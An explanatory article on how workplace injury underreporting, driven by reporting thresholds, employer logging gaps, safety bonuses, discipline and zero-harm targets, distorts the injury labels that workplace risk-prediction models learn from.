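# How injury underreporting corrupts the data that workplace safety models learn from

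## How a workplace injury becomes a training label

Underreporting of workplace injuries is the gap between the injuries people suffer at work and those recorded in employers' logs, insurance files and government statistics. Occupational health researchers have studied it for decades, chiefly because it makes dangerous workplaces look safer than they are. It is now also a problem for machine learning, because companies use past injury records to build models that estimate which sites, tasks or workers face the most risk. These models can learn only from the injuries that were recorded.

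A model of this kind learns from a table in which each row describes, say, one worker in one month or one site in one year. The *features* are the columns that serve as input (job, shift, hours worked, earlier incidents), and together they go by the letter x. The *label* is the outcome that the model learns to predict, here usually "injury recorded" or "no injury recorded". A *true injury* is a work-related injury that happened, whether or not anyone recorded it. A *recorded injury* is one that entered the employer's log, an insurance claim file or an official dataset. The *reporting probability*, written s, is the chance that a true injury becomes a recorded one. Since that chance may differ between a night-shift cleaner and a day-shift electrician, it often takes the form s(x):

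s(x) = P(injury recorded | true injury, features x)

The reporting probability covers everything that has to happen for an injury to reach the dataset, not only the worker's decision to speak up. Even an ordinary injury like a strained back must pass through many steps.

### From the lift to the log

Suppose a warehouse worker in the United States lifts a carton and feels something pull in the lower back. Nothing enters any record until the worker connects the pain with the lift and tells a supervisor. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies of this step and collected workers' reasons for not reporting. Nearly all the studies that covered reasons found that workers feared losing their job or a promotion, or being seen as complainers. Other workers were too busy, did not know whom to tell, or thought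 soreness was part of the job. Some were unsure that work had caused the pain, which is a reasonable doubt with back pain. Bonuses for injury-free months may also discourage reporting, though the evidence is mixed.

If the worker does speak up and sees a clinician, the choice of treatment largely determines whether the case will be recorded. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, requires employers to record a work-related injury that leads to death, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted duties, a job transfer, or medical treatment beyond first aid. Certain significant diagnoses, such as a fracture, also qualify. OSHA's list of first-aid treatments includes hot and cold packs, massage, elastic wraps, soft back belts and non-prescription painkillers at non-prescription strength. Many people treat a strained back with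 these. An X-ray by itself does not make a case recordable, because diagnostic procedures do not count as treatment. So an employer can lawfully leave a strained back off the log if the clinician recommends ice and drugstore ibuprofen, but must record the same injury if the clinician prescribes a stronger painkiller or rules out lifting for a few days.

An employer who wants to keep injuries off its log therefore has a reason to care about the prescription. Some health providers told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, that they had faced pressure to withhold treatment so that a company could avoid filing a report, according to Claims Journal (2009), an insurance trade publication. Their accounts show that such pressure exists, but not how common it is.

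The employer decides whether to record a case and has seven calendar days from learning of it to do so. Under OSHA's rules, the employer must determine whether the employee had an injury or illness, whether something at work caused it, contributed to it or significantly aggravated it, whether it is a new case, and whether it meets the recording criteria. If the answer to any of these is no, the case does not get a new line in the log. The rules lean towards recording, since employers must presume that an injury from an event at work is work-related unless a listed exception applies. Back injuries can still be hard to classify. A supervisor who remembers an employee's slipped disc from last year may call the new pain a recurrence, and may be right. OSHA also classes a strain as an injury when it results from a slip, trip, fall or similar accident, which describes one bad lift better than six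 months of slightly too many lifts. The employer also has a stake in the decision. OSHA picks some sites for inspection by their injury numbers, and GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that many insurers use injury rates when they set premiums.

Firms with ten or fewer employees, and firms in certain low-hazard industries, normally don't have to keep an injury log, so a strained back in an eight-person workshop would usually go unrecorded. Even these firms must tell OSHA about deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes.

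If the employer decides to record the strain, it becomes one line on OSHA Form 300, the log, with a date, a place, a short description and a mark for the most serious outcome. Form 301, the incident report, gives a fuller account. After the year ends, the employer totals the log on Form 300A, the summary, and posts it in the workplace from February to April. Certain employers must also submit data to OSHA electronically by early March. Cases can be lost at this stage simply because someone forgets to enter them. A worker who got only ice on Monday may be unable to come in the following week, and someone then has to remember the case and add it to the log.

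The summary also contains much less detail than the log. Form 300A has six boxes for counts (injuries, skin disorders, respiratory conditions, poisonings, hearing loss, other illnesses) and no descriptions, so a strained back and a crushed finger both add one to the same total. *COVID-19* (2023), a Department of Labor Office of Inspector General audit of how OSHA oversees warehouses, reports that OSHA could not analyse trends from such counts. Since January 2024, sites with 100 or more employees in the highest-hazard industries have also had to submit case details from Forms 300 and 301, which give model builders a row for each case rather than only totals for each site. OSHA expected about 766,000 cases from some 52,000 sites.

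### The survey, the claim file and the injury rate

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 200,000 employers and uses their answers to estimate national injury numbers by industry. Employers take those answers from the same logs, so a strain missing from the log is missing from the survey too. The Bureau does not verify the accuracy of what employers send, according to ISHN's *Many injury/illness records are not reliable, according to government study*, a trade-press summary of GAO's findings. The Bureau also promises employers confidentiality, so OSHA cannot learn from the survey which sites had the injuries.

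Workers' compensation insurance pays for treatment of work injuries and replaces part of the lost wages. Its claims are recorded separately from the log. Logging an injury does not open a claim, and a logged injury may not qualify for benefits. The worker has to file the claim, and may prefer to use sick leave and ordinary health insurance. If the worker does file, the insurer may dispute that work caused the injury. A back strain can therefore appear in only one of the two sets of records, and models trained on different sets would learn opposite labels for the same worker in the same week.

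Employers and regulators usually boil the log down to a recordable injury rate:

recordable injury rate = (recorded cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked by all employees

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the result is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a fictitious company with 11 cases and 130,000 hours has a rate of 16.9. If it counts only the five cases that involved days away from work, the rate is 7.7. Underreporting lowers the number of cases but not the hours worked, so leaving one of the 11 cases out of the log would reduce the overall rate to 15.4 even though the workplace is no safer.

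Other countries have different reporting thresholds. In Great Britain, regulations known as RIDDOR require an employer to notify the authorities of an ordinary injury only if it keeps the worker from normal duties for more than seven days. The British regulator considers these notifications alongside a household survey in which workers report their own injuries. A model trained on the notifications would have no data on a back injury that healed in five days, even if the employer reported honestly.

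### How many injuries go missing

A case has to pass every step to be recorded, so modest losses compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of workers with a strained back tell a supervisor, 70% of those get treatment or time off that makes the case recordable, and employers log 90% of recordable cases. The share of these injuries that gets recorded is then s = 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.38. Of every 100 injured workers, 40 don't tell a supervisor, 18 do but receive only first aid, which employers can lawfully leave out, and about 4 have recordable injuries that the employer fails to log. The dataset doesn't distinguish between these reasons for a missing case.

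Studies usually measure only some of the steps from injury to training label. Kyung and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of whether workers reported to management or filed for compensation, and excluded studies of what employers and physicians did afterwards. In those 20 studies, between 20% and 91% of workers with an injury or illness had not reported it.

A range that wide is close to useless as an estimate of s, and much of the spread exists because the studies asked different questions. The 20% figure comes from a study that asked apprentice carpenters whether they had told management about injuries over their entire careers. The 91% figure is about compensation claims, and comes from nursing home workers who had had low back pain at least once in the previous three months. Much of that pain would never have justified a claim, so the figure does not mean that nine in ten valid claims went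 unfiled. Memory may also contribute to the spread. Kyung and colleagues point out that people looking back over many years may recall only the severe injuries, which are also the most likely to have been reported to a supervisor.

The rate of underreporting also depends on whom the worker was supposed to tell. Non-reporting to management ranged from 20% to 74%, and non-filing of compensation claims from 25% to 91%. In one study that asked the same people about both, 67% of Las Vegas hotel room cleaners with pain they attributed to their work had not told management, and 74% had not filed a claim. The studies also vary in quality. Thirteen of the 20 used convenience samples, meaning whoever was easy to reach, and several had low response rates or did not state them.

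The most informative comparison is between injuries of different severity in the same state. In a 2000 Michigan study that the review includes, Rosenman and colleagues found that 74% of workers with a diagnosed work-related disorder of the neck, arm or low back had not filed a compensation claim. Among those who had missed more than seven days of work in a row, only 25% had not filed. Biddle and Roberts found a similar pattern in Michigan in 2003. No claim was filed by 68% of workers with pain that a physician had identified, 45% of those who lost time, and 27% of those absent for more than a week. Both studies started with 1,598 workers, so they probably share a sample and should not count as independent confirmations.

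If Rosenman's figures are read as reporting probabilities for the claim file, s is about 0.26 across all the diagnosed cases and about 0.75 for injuries that kept someone at home for over a week. The claim file therefore misses about a quarter of even these longer absences. No single correction factor would fit both groups, which is why s is written as a function, s(x). It is much less clear whether s also varies with age, sex or working hours. The studies in the review have conflicting results on all three, and Kyung and colleagues rate most of the evidence on who reports less as low or very low certainty.

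### Missing paperwork is a separate gap

Whole establishments are also missing from OSHA's data because their employers don't submit the required records. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that an average of 59% of establishments failed to submit their mandatory Form 300A from 2016 to 2020. The inspector general repeated the figure in a November 2026 report, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026), but did not do a new count, so the figure still describes 2016 to 2020.

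GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that employers submitted summaries for 35% of the sites covered by the requirement in 2016, 42% in 2017 and 46% in 2018. GAO had to infer from Census data which sites had to file, and it warns that these estimates alone cannot determine legal compliance. It also excluded some submissions for technical reasons, such as a missing industry code. Including them all would raise the share by about seven percentage points a year at most, so most of the gap would remain. OSHA disputed the inspector general's methods, mainly over how it chooses sites to inspect, but agreed that it needed a better view of injuries in warehouses.

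The 59% figure describes filing, not the share of injuries that employers hide. A site that never files may still keep a careful log and post its summary every February, and a site that files on time may leave out half its injuries. The incomplete total enters the dataset as a false label, while the site that didn't file has no row, so a model trained on the data has no label for it. The missing rows do harm if the absent sites differ from the rest. They may well differ, since the inspector general found non-filing rates of 16% in warehousing and 46% among online retailers.

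The inspector general found 195 warehouses and online retailers, each with between 100 and 1,935 employees, that reported no injuries or illnesses for fiscal year 2020. At the warehouse industry's rate for that year, 4.8 cases per 100 workers, even a site with 100 workers would have about five cases on average. Some of the zeros may be genuine, especially among the online retailers, whose recorded rates are low. But nobody can tell from the summary form alone whether a site had no injuries or didn't record them, and as of the inspector general's 2023 report, OSHA had not audited injury data on its own initiative since 2009.

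## Do safety rewards, discipline and zero-harm targets reduce reporting?

Many employers pay workers or managers when few injuries are recorded, discipline workers who get hurt, or publicly commit to having no injuries. Critics argue that these policies make injuries less likely to be reported without making the work any safer. They have some direct evidence about discipline, but surprisingly little about bonuses for injury-free periods, the policy they criticise most.

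### Who gains when an injury goes unrecorded

The policies differ in what triggers the reward or penalty, and therefore in who benefits from silence.

| Policy | What triggers the reward or penalty | Who gains if an injury goes unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-based incentive for workers | A low number of recorded injuries over some period | The injured worker and, under a team prize, the whole team |
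| Behaviour-based incentive | Safe acts, or pointing out hazards | Nobody |
| Discipline after an injury | An injury that comes to the employer's notice | The injured worker |
| Post-incident drug test | A reported injury or accident | A worker who might fail the test |
| Rate-based incentive for managers | A low number of recorded injuries in the manager's unit | The manager |
| Claims-based insurance premium | Claims that reach the insurer | Whoever pays the premium, usually the employer |
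| Zero-harm target | Nothing by itself, unless the company ties it to pay, contracts or careers | Anyone whose standing depends on the count |

GAO's 2012 report on incentives gives examples of a rate-based incentive, which pays workers $100 for a year with no reported injuries, and a behaviour-based incentive, which gives a gift card to a worker who points out a hazard. Team prizes carry an extra risk, because everyone on the team loses the reward when one worker reports an injury.

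The effect of discipline is less clear-cut because it depends on what triggers the discipline. An employer who warns everyone seen without safety goggles gives nobody a reason to hide an injury. But if the employer gives warnings only after eye injuries, a worker gets into trouble by reporting one. Similarly, a drug test after every reported injury may discourage workers from reporting a cut hand, while random testing does not.

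A supervisor whose bonus depends on injury numbers can distort the data more than a worker, who can usually hide only one injury at a time. Customers can also put pressure on the whole company, since some ask for a manufacturer's injury rate before signing a contract. GAO estimated that 38% of contract manufacturers whose prospective customers had asked for the rate used rate-based incentives, compared with 13% of those whose customers had not. Employers also have a motive to underreport when regulators use injury numbers to choose which sites to inspect.

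These policies were common in US manufacturing in 2010, when GAO surveyed a representative sample of worksites with at least 11 workers. It estimated that 22% had rate-based incentives, 14% had behaviour-based ones, 69% disciplined workers for unsafe behaviour, and 56% tested for drugs or alcohol after an incident. Rate-based incentives were more common at large sites (45%) than at small ones (13%). Only about 0.3% of manufacturers had a rate-based incentive without any of the other three policies, so a comparison of sites with and without rate-based incentives usually compares several policies at once.

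### The argument against rate-based incentives

The critics' argument has four steps.

1. The reward depends on the record, not on the injury.
2. For the person who wants the reward, hiding an injury is cheaper than preventing one.
3. Someone can hide the injury.
4. So some injuries go unrecorded that would otherwise have entered the log.

The first premise holds by definition for rate-based incentives but not for behaviour-based ones. An employer can also weaken it by penalising concealment. *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) describes a large university building project in Colorado that rewarded workers and supervisors for few injuries but penalised people for failing to report them. Managers also tried to remove hazards. The site recorded many minor injuries and very few serious ones, the opposite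 of what one would expect if workers were hiding whatever they could.

The second premise is plausible for workers because they often have little control over the hazards. The carpenters surveyed by Lipscomb and colleagues mentioned the speed of the work more often than any other influence on safety. An apprentice can't slow down a building project, so it is easier to keep quiet about a sore shoulder. But workers who don't report an injury may face untreated pain, medical bills and lost compensation. A worker who hid a broken wrist and missed six weeks of work would give up wage replacement worth far more than a $100 bonus.

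The third premise fails for the worst injuries because an amputation is hard to hide from co-workers, a hospital and an employer, and a death is even harder to hide. Strains, bruises and small cuts are easier to conceal. If rate-based incentives suppress reports, the missing injuries should be mostly minor ones, and the effect should be strongest where the reward is large.

Even if all three premises hold, a bonus can suppress a report only if the worker was otherwise willing to make it. Where people already keep quiet because they fear for their jobs, a bonus has few reports left to suppress. Bonuses might therefore do the most harm at workplaces where people normally report injuries. GAO, however, suggests that the same incentive may have no effect on reporting where the safety culture is good. Either view could be right, and the argument provides no estimate of how many injuries go unreported.

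### Evidence from workers and managers

GAO looked for research published between 2001 and 2011 and found six US studies of safety incentives that met its standards. Only two looked at reporting, and neither found a link between incentives and reporting. This is weak evidence that incentives are harmless, because only one study concerned rate-based incentives. That study, Brown and colleagues (2005), asked nurses in two states how often people at their workplaces reported injuries. The other, Lauver and Lester (2007), studied behaviour-based incentives, which give workers no reason to hide an injury. Both relied on workers' beliefs about reporting and did not compare injuries with records.

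GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, several of whom thought that rate-based incentives could discourage reporting. Some explained that there was little research because, without access to workers' medical records, researchers can't identify those who didn't report their injuries. The experts' suspicion about incentives is reasonable, but it rests on much the same reasoning as the four steps above, so it adds little independent evidence.

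An older case study comes closer to measuring the missing injuries. For *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999), Pransky and colleagues surveyed 110 workers doing similar tasks at three industrial facilities, and interviewed managers and health and safety staff. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but over 85% had had work-related symptoms. Many of those symptoms may have been too mild to record, but 30% of the workers had lost time or worked under restrictions because of their condition, which normally makes a work-related case recordable. Even if every official report came from this group, fewer than one in six of them had reported.

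Managers at these facilities wanted to reach zero reported injuries and misunderstood what the rules required them to record. Workers' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisal, a belief that pain was a normal part of work or ageing, and management's failure to respond to earlier reports. Pransky and colleagues concluded that the incentives indirectly but significantly reduced reporting. However, they had no comparison group and acknowledged that a firmer answer would need data from similar workplaces without incentives, or from before and after an incentive began.

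In 2011, Lipscomb and colleagues gave an anonymous questionnaire to apprentice carpenters in union training programmes in St Louis, southern Illinois and Chicago, and 1,020 responded, 85% of those approached. The apprentices said which of eight policies their current employer used and how often people on their site reported injuries, which allowed a rough comparison of reporting under different policies. Fewer than half said injuries were reported "always" or "most of the time", and 31% said "rarely" or "never".

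Discipline made the largest difference. Among the 70 apprentices who said their employer disciplined injured workers or threatened to, 24% thought people on the site reported injuries all or most of the time, compared with 48% of the other apprentices. Lipscomb and colleagues estimated the reduction at about half, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 66%. Only 30% of the first group felt they could report an injury without worrying about their job, compared with 66% of the others.

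Reporting was slightly more common on sites that rewarded workers. On sites with individual prizes, 56% of the apprentices said that people reported injuries all or most of the time, compared with 45% on sites without them. The results for group prizes were similar. Bonuses for supervisors made no visible difference, but only 58 of the apprentices who answered the question worked on sites that had them, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

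These results don't show that prizes encourage people to report. Companies that hand out prizes may also be better organised, and rewards in this survey tended to go together with safety coaching. Apprentices also may not know about injuries that co-workers successfully hid, which makes reporting look most complete where hiding works best. The result for discipline has a similar weakness, since an employer who punishes injured workers may also frighten them in other ways. Lipscomb and colleagues had too few cases to separate the effects of the policies, and they warn that the lack of an association doesn't mean the incentives had no effect.

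The carpenters disagreed about prizes. One wrote that prizes were the only thing that worked, because people then tried harder to be safe. Another said that incentives led crews to hide injuries: "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." More of the comments were about losing work. Several carpenters said that employers laid off people who reported injuries, sometimes after waiting a few months. About 15% of the apprentices knew of co-workers who had used private health insurance for a work injury. Of those apprentices, 64% attributed this to employers' dislike of people who file compensation claims, while 37% mentioned discipline or lost prizes. The questionnaire combined discipline and lost prizes into one answer, so the results don't show how much the prizes contributed.

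Morantz and Mas (2008) studied a large retail chain and, by GAO's account, found evidence that drug testing after accidents may discourage reports of relatively minor injuries that are easy to hide. Lipscomb and colleagues found no such link among the carpenters, although nearly half of them worked on sites with post-injury tests. The retail study probably deserves more weight, since the carpenters were only giving their impressions of a building site, but a single retail chain is a narrow basis for a general claim.

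### A premium discount for Finnish farmers

Employees may keep quiet about an injury because they fear their boss or don't want to let down their team, as well as to keep a bonus. Self-employed farmers have no boss or team, so they offer a cleaner test of a financial reward. *Effects of Premium Discount on Workers' Compensation Claims in Agriculture in Finland* (Rautiainen, Ledolter and colleagues, 2005) examines an insurance scheme that in July 1997 began rewarding farmers for not claiming. Each year without a claim took 10% off the premium, up to 50%, and a claim reduced the discount by 10 percentage points.

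The researchers sorted 132,134 injury claims from 1990 to 2003 by how long the farmer was disabled. They compared the monthly claim rate before and after the discount, adjusting for seasonal patterns and three other policy changes. They reasoned that underreporting should mostly affect minor injuries, while a fall at every level of severity would point to real prevention. Overall, the claim rate fell by 10.2%.

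| Days of disability | Claims, 1990–2003 | Change after the discount | Statistically significant? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 14,296 | −16.3% | Yes |
| 1–6 | 17,043 | −14.1% | Yes |
| 7–13 | 36,735 | −19.5% | Yes |
| 14–29 | 32,436 | −8.4% | Yes, but only just |
| 30–89 | 23,542 | +0.1% | No |
| 90–364 | 6,738 | −11.7% | No |
| 365 or more | 1,344 | +17.9% | No |

Claims fell for the shorter disabilities but did not clearly change for those of 30 days or more, which could be a sign of underreporting. But Rautiainen and colleagues point out that the discount was too small to explain the whole pattern. They estimate that one claim cost a farmer about half a year's premium, spread over five years, or 0.39% of annual income in 1996 and 0.65% in 2004. Compensation for two to four weeks of disability was worth between 3.9% and 8.1% of annual income, so a farmer who left such an injury unclaimed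 to protect the discount would have lost many times what the discount was worth.

The drop was also larger among injuries with 7 to 13 lost days than among injuries with no lost time, even though farmers had the least to lose by not reporting the latter. Rautiainen and colleagues conclude that farmers probably both reported less and hurt themselves less. They also consider whether lost-time claims were missing because farmers overestimated the discount, being used to more valuable no-claims discounts on their cars.

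The two readings rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the claims data. If severe injuries are a good guide to the true number of injuries, nearly all of the fall in minor claims was underreporting. But more careful farmers might have fewer cuts and sprains and just as many serious accidents with machinery. Much of the fall in claims for injuries of one to four weeks must have come from prevention if farmers understood the money involved. Without a comparison group, the researchers also couldn't rule out the effects of other changes in Finnish farming at about the same time. The overall fall, like the one for injuries of 14 to 29 days, is statistically significant at the 5% level only if one assumes in advance that the discount could not have raised claims.

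So the study gives better evidence that a financial reward changes the claim file than that it changes the number of people hurt. Anyone who takes training labels from the claim file can't tell how much of the change to correct for. A team bonus in a factory might distort the file more or less than this discount does.

### Zero as a vision and zero as a target

A zero-harm target doesn't have to reward or punish anyone, so its effect depends heavily on how managers use it. In *Vision Zero*, Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017) defend zero as a commitment to a long-term process of making work safer, rather than a quota. They assume that all accidents and work-related harm are preventable. In their view, a company misuses the idea if it holds people accountable for reaching zero, adds financial incentives or concentrates on injury rates. Critics have accused zero programmes of encouraging underreporting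 and manipulation of the numbers. Zwetsloot and colleagues treat these as risks of applying the idea badly.

Their main evidence comes from Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of commitment, communication, culture and learning*, a study of 27 European companies that had adopted a zero-accident vision. It used interviews, workshops and a survey with 8,819 respondents. Workers at these companies reportedly had more say over safety than workers at other firms with strong safety records, and managers tended to ask questions rather than give orders. This is useful evidence against the idea that a zero-accident vision always brings a punitive culture. The study provides no evidence about s, because it was designed to examine how companies put the vision into practice and not to compare injuries with records.

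Sherratt and Dainty, in *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, find the defence unconvincing. They ask why zero shouldn't be the goal if all accidents are preventable. They argue that zero is inevitably a number, and that an idea so easy to misunderstand is unlikely to work well in practice. They also point to a New Zealand aluminium smelter, which defenders count as a success, that did treat zero as a goal. It cut injuries by persistently removing hazards rather than through any novel approach to safety. The case conflicts with both sides' arguments, since defenders say that zero is not a target and critics say that targeting it backfires.

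Zero-harm targets do sometimes encourage punishment or the fear of it, as critics warn. *The corporate quest for zero accidents*, a case study of the steel company Tata, describes several managers who insisted on punishing unsafe behaviour, partly because of the ambition to eliminate all accidents. One of the American carpenters had worked for a contractor that needed a "0% accident policy" to keep a major customer, and had the strong impression that an injury would mean losing the job. In both cases the target contributed to discipline or the threat of it, and discipline is the policy with the clearest link to underreporting. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, notes that such programmes may inspire some people but alienate others, who think zero is unattainable in a high-risk industry.

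Sherratt and Dainty also tried to compare results in *UK construction safety* (2017). Their figures appear in Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a hostile commentary by a firm of accident investigators that favours zero-harm commitments. Sherratt and Dainty used company websites to sort 20 of the largest UK construction companies into nine with a zero-harm programme and eleven without. Between 2011–12 and 2014–15, the zero-harm group had four deaths and 214 major injuries, and the other group had no deaths and 135 major injuries. Adjusted for turnover, this was about seven deaths or major injuries per £1 billion in the zero-harm group and six in the other.

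The gap between seven and six is small, and rounding alone could account for much of it. The split in deaths, four against none, looks more striking, but if deaths were distributed at random in proportion to the two groups' turnover, all four would be in the zero-harm group about one time in nine. Neucom also believes that three of the four happened at one contractor, Laing O'Rourke, whose commitment to zero it doubts. Moving that company to the other group would leave one death in the zero-harm group and three in the other. A company's website is also a poor guide to what happens on site. Neucom mentions a safety director at a major contractor who called the firm's version of zero harm window dressing for clients.

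The comparison is also limited because it counts only deaths and major injuries, which are the hardest to hide. It could not have detected a zero-harm policy that stopped workers from reporting injuries such as strained backs.

### How much a year without injuries means

Bonuses and zero-harm targets often treat a year with no recorded injuries as an achievement. At a small site it is frequently luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workshop with 50 workers would record 1.5 injuries in an average year. If injuries happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year with none is

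P(no recorded injuries) = e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

Even with no change in safety or reporting, the workshop would record no injuries in 22% of years, so its manager could collect a bonus roughly every four or five years by chance.

If the manager halves the hazards, the expected number of recorded injuries falls to 0.75 and the chance of a clean year rises to 47%. Both figures are the same if the manager instead frightens workers into keeping quiet about half of the injuries they would have reported, so a clean year is equally good evidence for either explanation.

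A large site is very unlikely to have a year without injuries by luck. With 500 workers and the same injury rate, the chance would be about one in three million. Park and Yoon (2021), in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, studied a large South Korean electronics company that had received no reports of, or compensation claims for, work-related muscle and joint disorders since 2016. In a 2017 survey, 55% of the 2,862 respondents reported muscle or joint symptoms in the past year, and 16% had taken at least one day off because of them. Only 11.7% of those invited responded, and many of the symptoms may have been unrelated to work or too mild for a claim. Even so, at least some of them very probably should have been recorded.

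Park and Yoon list eight reasons why workers didn't report injuries. The most common was that the symptoms were mild and soon passed, and the second was that workers didn't want to make a fuss for their department and supervisors. None of the eight was the loss of a bonus, so a company can apparently reach zero reported injuries without offering one.

Even an accurate count of zero injuries may not reflect the worst hazards. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. GAO notes that the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury and illness rates. Such rates mostly count ordinary injuries, like strains, cuts and falls. A fault that could cause an explosion doesn't raise them until the explosion happens, so a refinery could have careful workers, complete records and a low injury rate while the risk of a disaster grew.

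An independent panel found in 2007 that workers at Texas City had also feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. This doesn't prove that the bonuses caused the explosion, or even the fear. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines cite the panel's report for the conclusion that preventing personal injuries does not help reduce the risk of such process accidents. John Green, a senior safety manager at Laing O'Rourke and a prominent critic of zero harm, went further. He told Construction Manager, a trade magazine, that research had found no correlation between eliminating minor accidents and preventing deaths or major incidents.

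### Prevention or silence?

Employers and insurers reply that rewards lower injury rates by making people more careful. Lawrence Halprin, a lawyer for the Great American Insurance Company, made this argument to a federal advisory committee in response to OSHA's guidance against rate-based rewards. He said that clients' catastrophic claims, those above $475,000, were 59% below actuarial estimates, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *Insurers to OSHA*. Catastrophic claims are a sensible measure because they are very hard to hide. But the figure compares the insurer's clients with an estimate rather than comparing clients with and without rewards, so the difference could come from the insurer choosing careful clients.

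Joseph Van Houten, a safety director at Johnson & Johnson and an employer representative on the committee, said, however, that with a number of these programmes, injuries classed as unrelated to work rose sharply because people went to their own doctors instead of reporting them as work injuries. This is an anecdote, but it suggests a test. If a bonus only moves injuries out of the work injury records, they should appear in ordinary health insurance records.

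Research on whether incentives prevent injuries is inconclusive. Three of the six incentive studies in GAO's review found lower injury rates, but two of them lumped rate-based and behaviour-based incentives together. The third, by Hinze (2002), found a reduction with behaviour-based incentives and no effect with rate-based ones. Neither side can easily explain the lack of effect, because prevention and underreporting would each have lowered the recorded rate. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering controls, which remove or contain a hazard at its source, worked better than other approaches. Their results did not match earlier reviews that had credited economic incentives with preventing accidents. The employers' claim that incentives prevent injuries and the claim that bonuses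 suppress reports both need better support.

The number of recorded injuries is the true number multiplied by s, the share that gets recorded. Suppose a factory has 100 back strains a year and records 50 of them. It introduces a bonus, and the next year it records 30. The number of strains may have fallen from 100 to 60, s may have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, or both may have fallen by less. We can't tell which from the log alone.

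An anonymous survey of the same workers before and after the bonus could separate them, since workers would describe about 60 strains in the first case and about 100 in the second. Data on fractures and hospital admissions would also help, provided that whatever prevents strains also prevents fractures, an assumption that caused trouble in Finland. Researchers would also need to compare the factory with similar ones that had no bonus, because companies may well introduce a bonus after an unusually bad year, which tends to be followed by a better one whatever the company does.

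The dates in the log might be an easier way to detect underreporting. If a crew earns its bonus after 100 days without an injury, workers who are hiding strains have a reason to wait until the crew has earned it before reporting them. If reported strains cluster just after day 100, it would be hard to credit prevention for the injury-free period.

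## Underreporting as an error in the labels

The rule that recorded injuries equal true injuries times the share recorded also applies to every row of a training table. Let r(x) be the true injury probability, meaning the chance that a worker or site with features x has a true injury in the period the row covers. If there are no false reports, then

P(injury recorded | x) = r(x) × s(x)

A model that fits its labels well therefore learns r(x)s(x), although its users will usually read the output as r(x). Nothing in the training process reveals this mistake, because r(x)s(x) is the probability of the label.

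Assuming that there are no false reports is a simplification. OSHA's rules favor recording, so some back pain that began at home will end up in the log. As an invented example, suppose 5% of workers have a true injury in a year and employers record half of these injuries, which gives 2.5 records per 100 workers. If one in 200 of the uninjured workers also had a false record, that would add about 0.5. Rare false reports can matter because there are so many uninjured workers. But missing records cause larger distortions, which are easiest to see when there are no false records.

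### Three patterns of missing injuries

The effect on a model depends on how s varies, as three examples with invented numbers show.

Suppose first that s, the probability that an injury is reported, is 0.5 at every site. A site with 8 true injuries per 100 workers records 4, and a site with 4 records 2, so their ranking stays the same. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of methods for incomplete labels, notes that any constant reporting probability preserves the ranking, and that dividing the model's output by the constant gives the true probabilities. A company that sends its safety adviser to the ten highest-ranked sites would choose the right ten. If it acts only where the predicted rate exceeds 5 per 100, it would overlook the site with 8. It would also estimate the benefit of a new machine guard at half its real value.

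A wrong guess at the constant doesn't make the ranking any worse. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves that multiplying every estimated labelling probability by the same factor leaves the best possible ranking unchanged.

The ranking of sites by risk can reverse when s, the share of injuries reported, varies between sites. Suppose site A has 10 true injuries per 100 workers and s = 0.3, so it records 3. Site B has 5 true injuries per 100 workers and s = 0.8, so it records 4. A model trained on these records would rate site B as more dangerous, although it is half as dangerous as site A. The ranking reverses whenever the safer site reports more fully and the ratio between the reporting rates (here about 2.7) exceeds the ratio between the true injury rates (here 2). This is an example of *feature-dependent label error*, in which the frequency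 of wrong labels varies with the model's input features.

Unequal reporting is harmful when the more dangerous sites report less, because this can change how sites rank by danger. If the more dangerous sites report more fully, they still rank highest and look even worse by comparison. Bekker and Davis describe a similar pattern in medicine, where diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose, so the most obvious cases are the most likely to be labeled.

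Some evidence suggests that reporting rates differ between workplaces. Park and Yoon cite a study by Probst and colleagues in which 81% of eligible injuries went unreported in organisations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% in those with a positive one. The share of injuries reported, s, was thus 0.19 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. If two sites had these rates, the one with the poor climate could have more than two and a half times as many injuries as the other and still record fewer. Kyung and colleagues conclude, on mostly weak evidence, that underreporting is common among low-paid workers from ethnic minorities and in stressful workplaces. A model may therefore underrate the risk of the jobs these workers do.

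In US construction, too, states that report few nonfatal injuries tend to have high death rates, and vice versa, according to RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012). The states with few reported injuries and high death rates tended to be in the South and to have lower wages, fewer union members and lower compensation benefits. The nonfatal rates rely on employers' reports to the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, while the deaths come from a separate census of fatal injuries, according to CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*.

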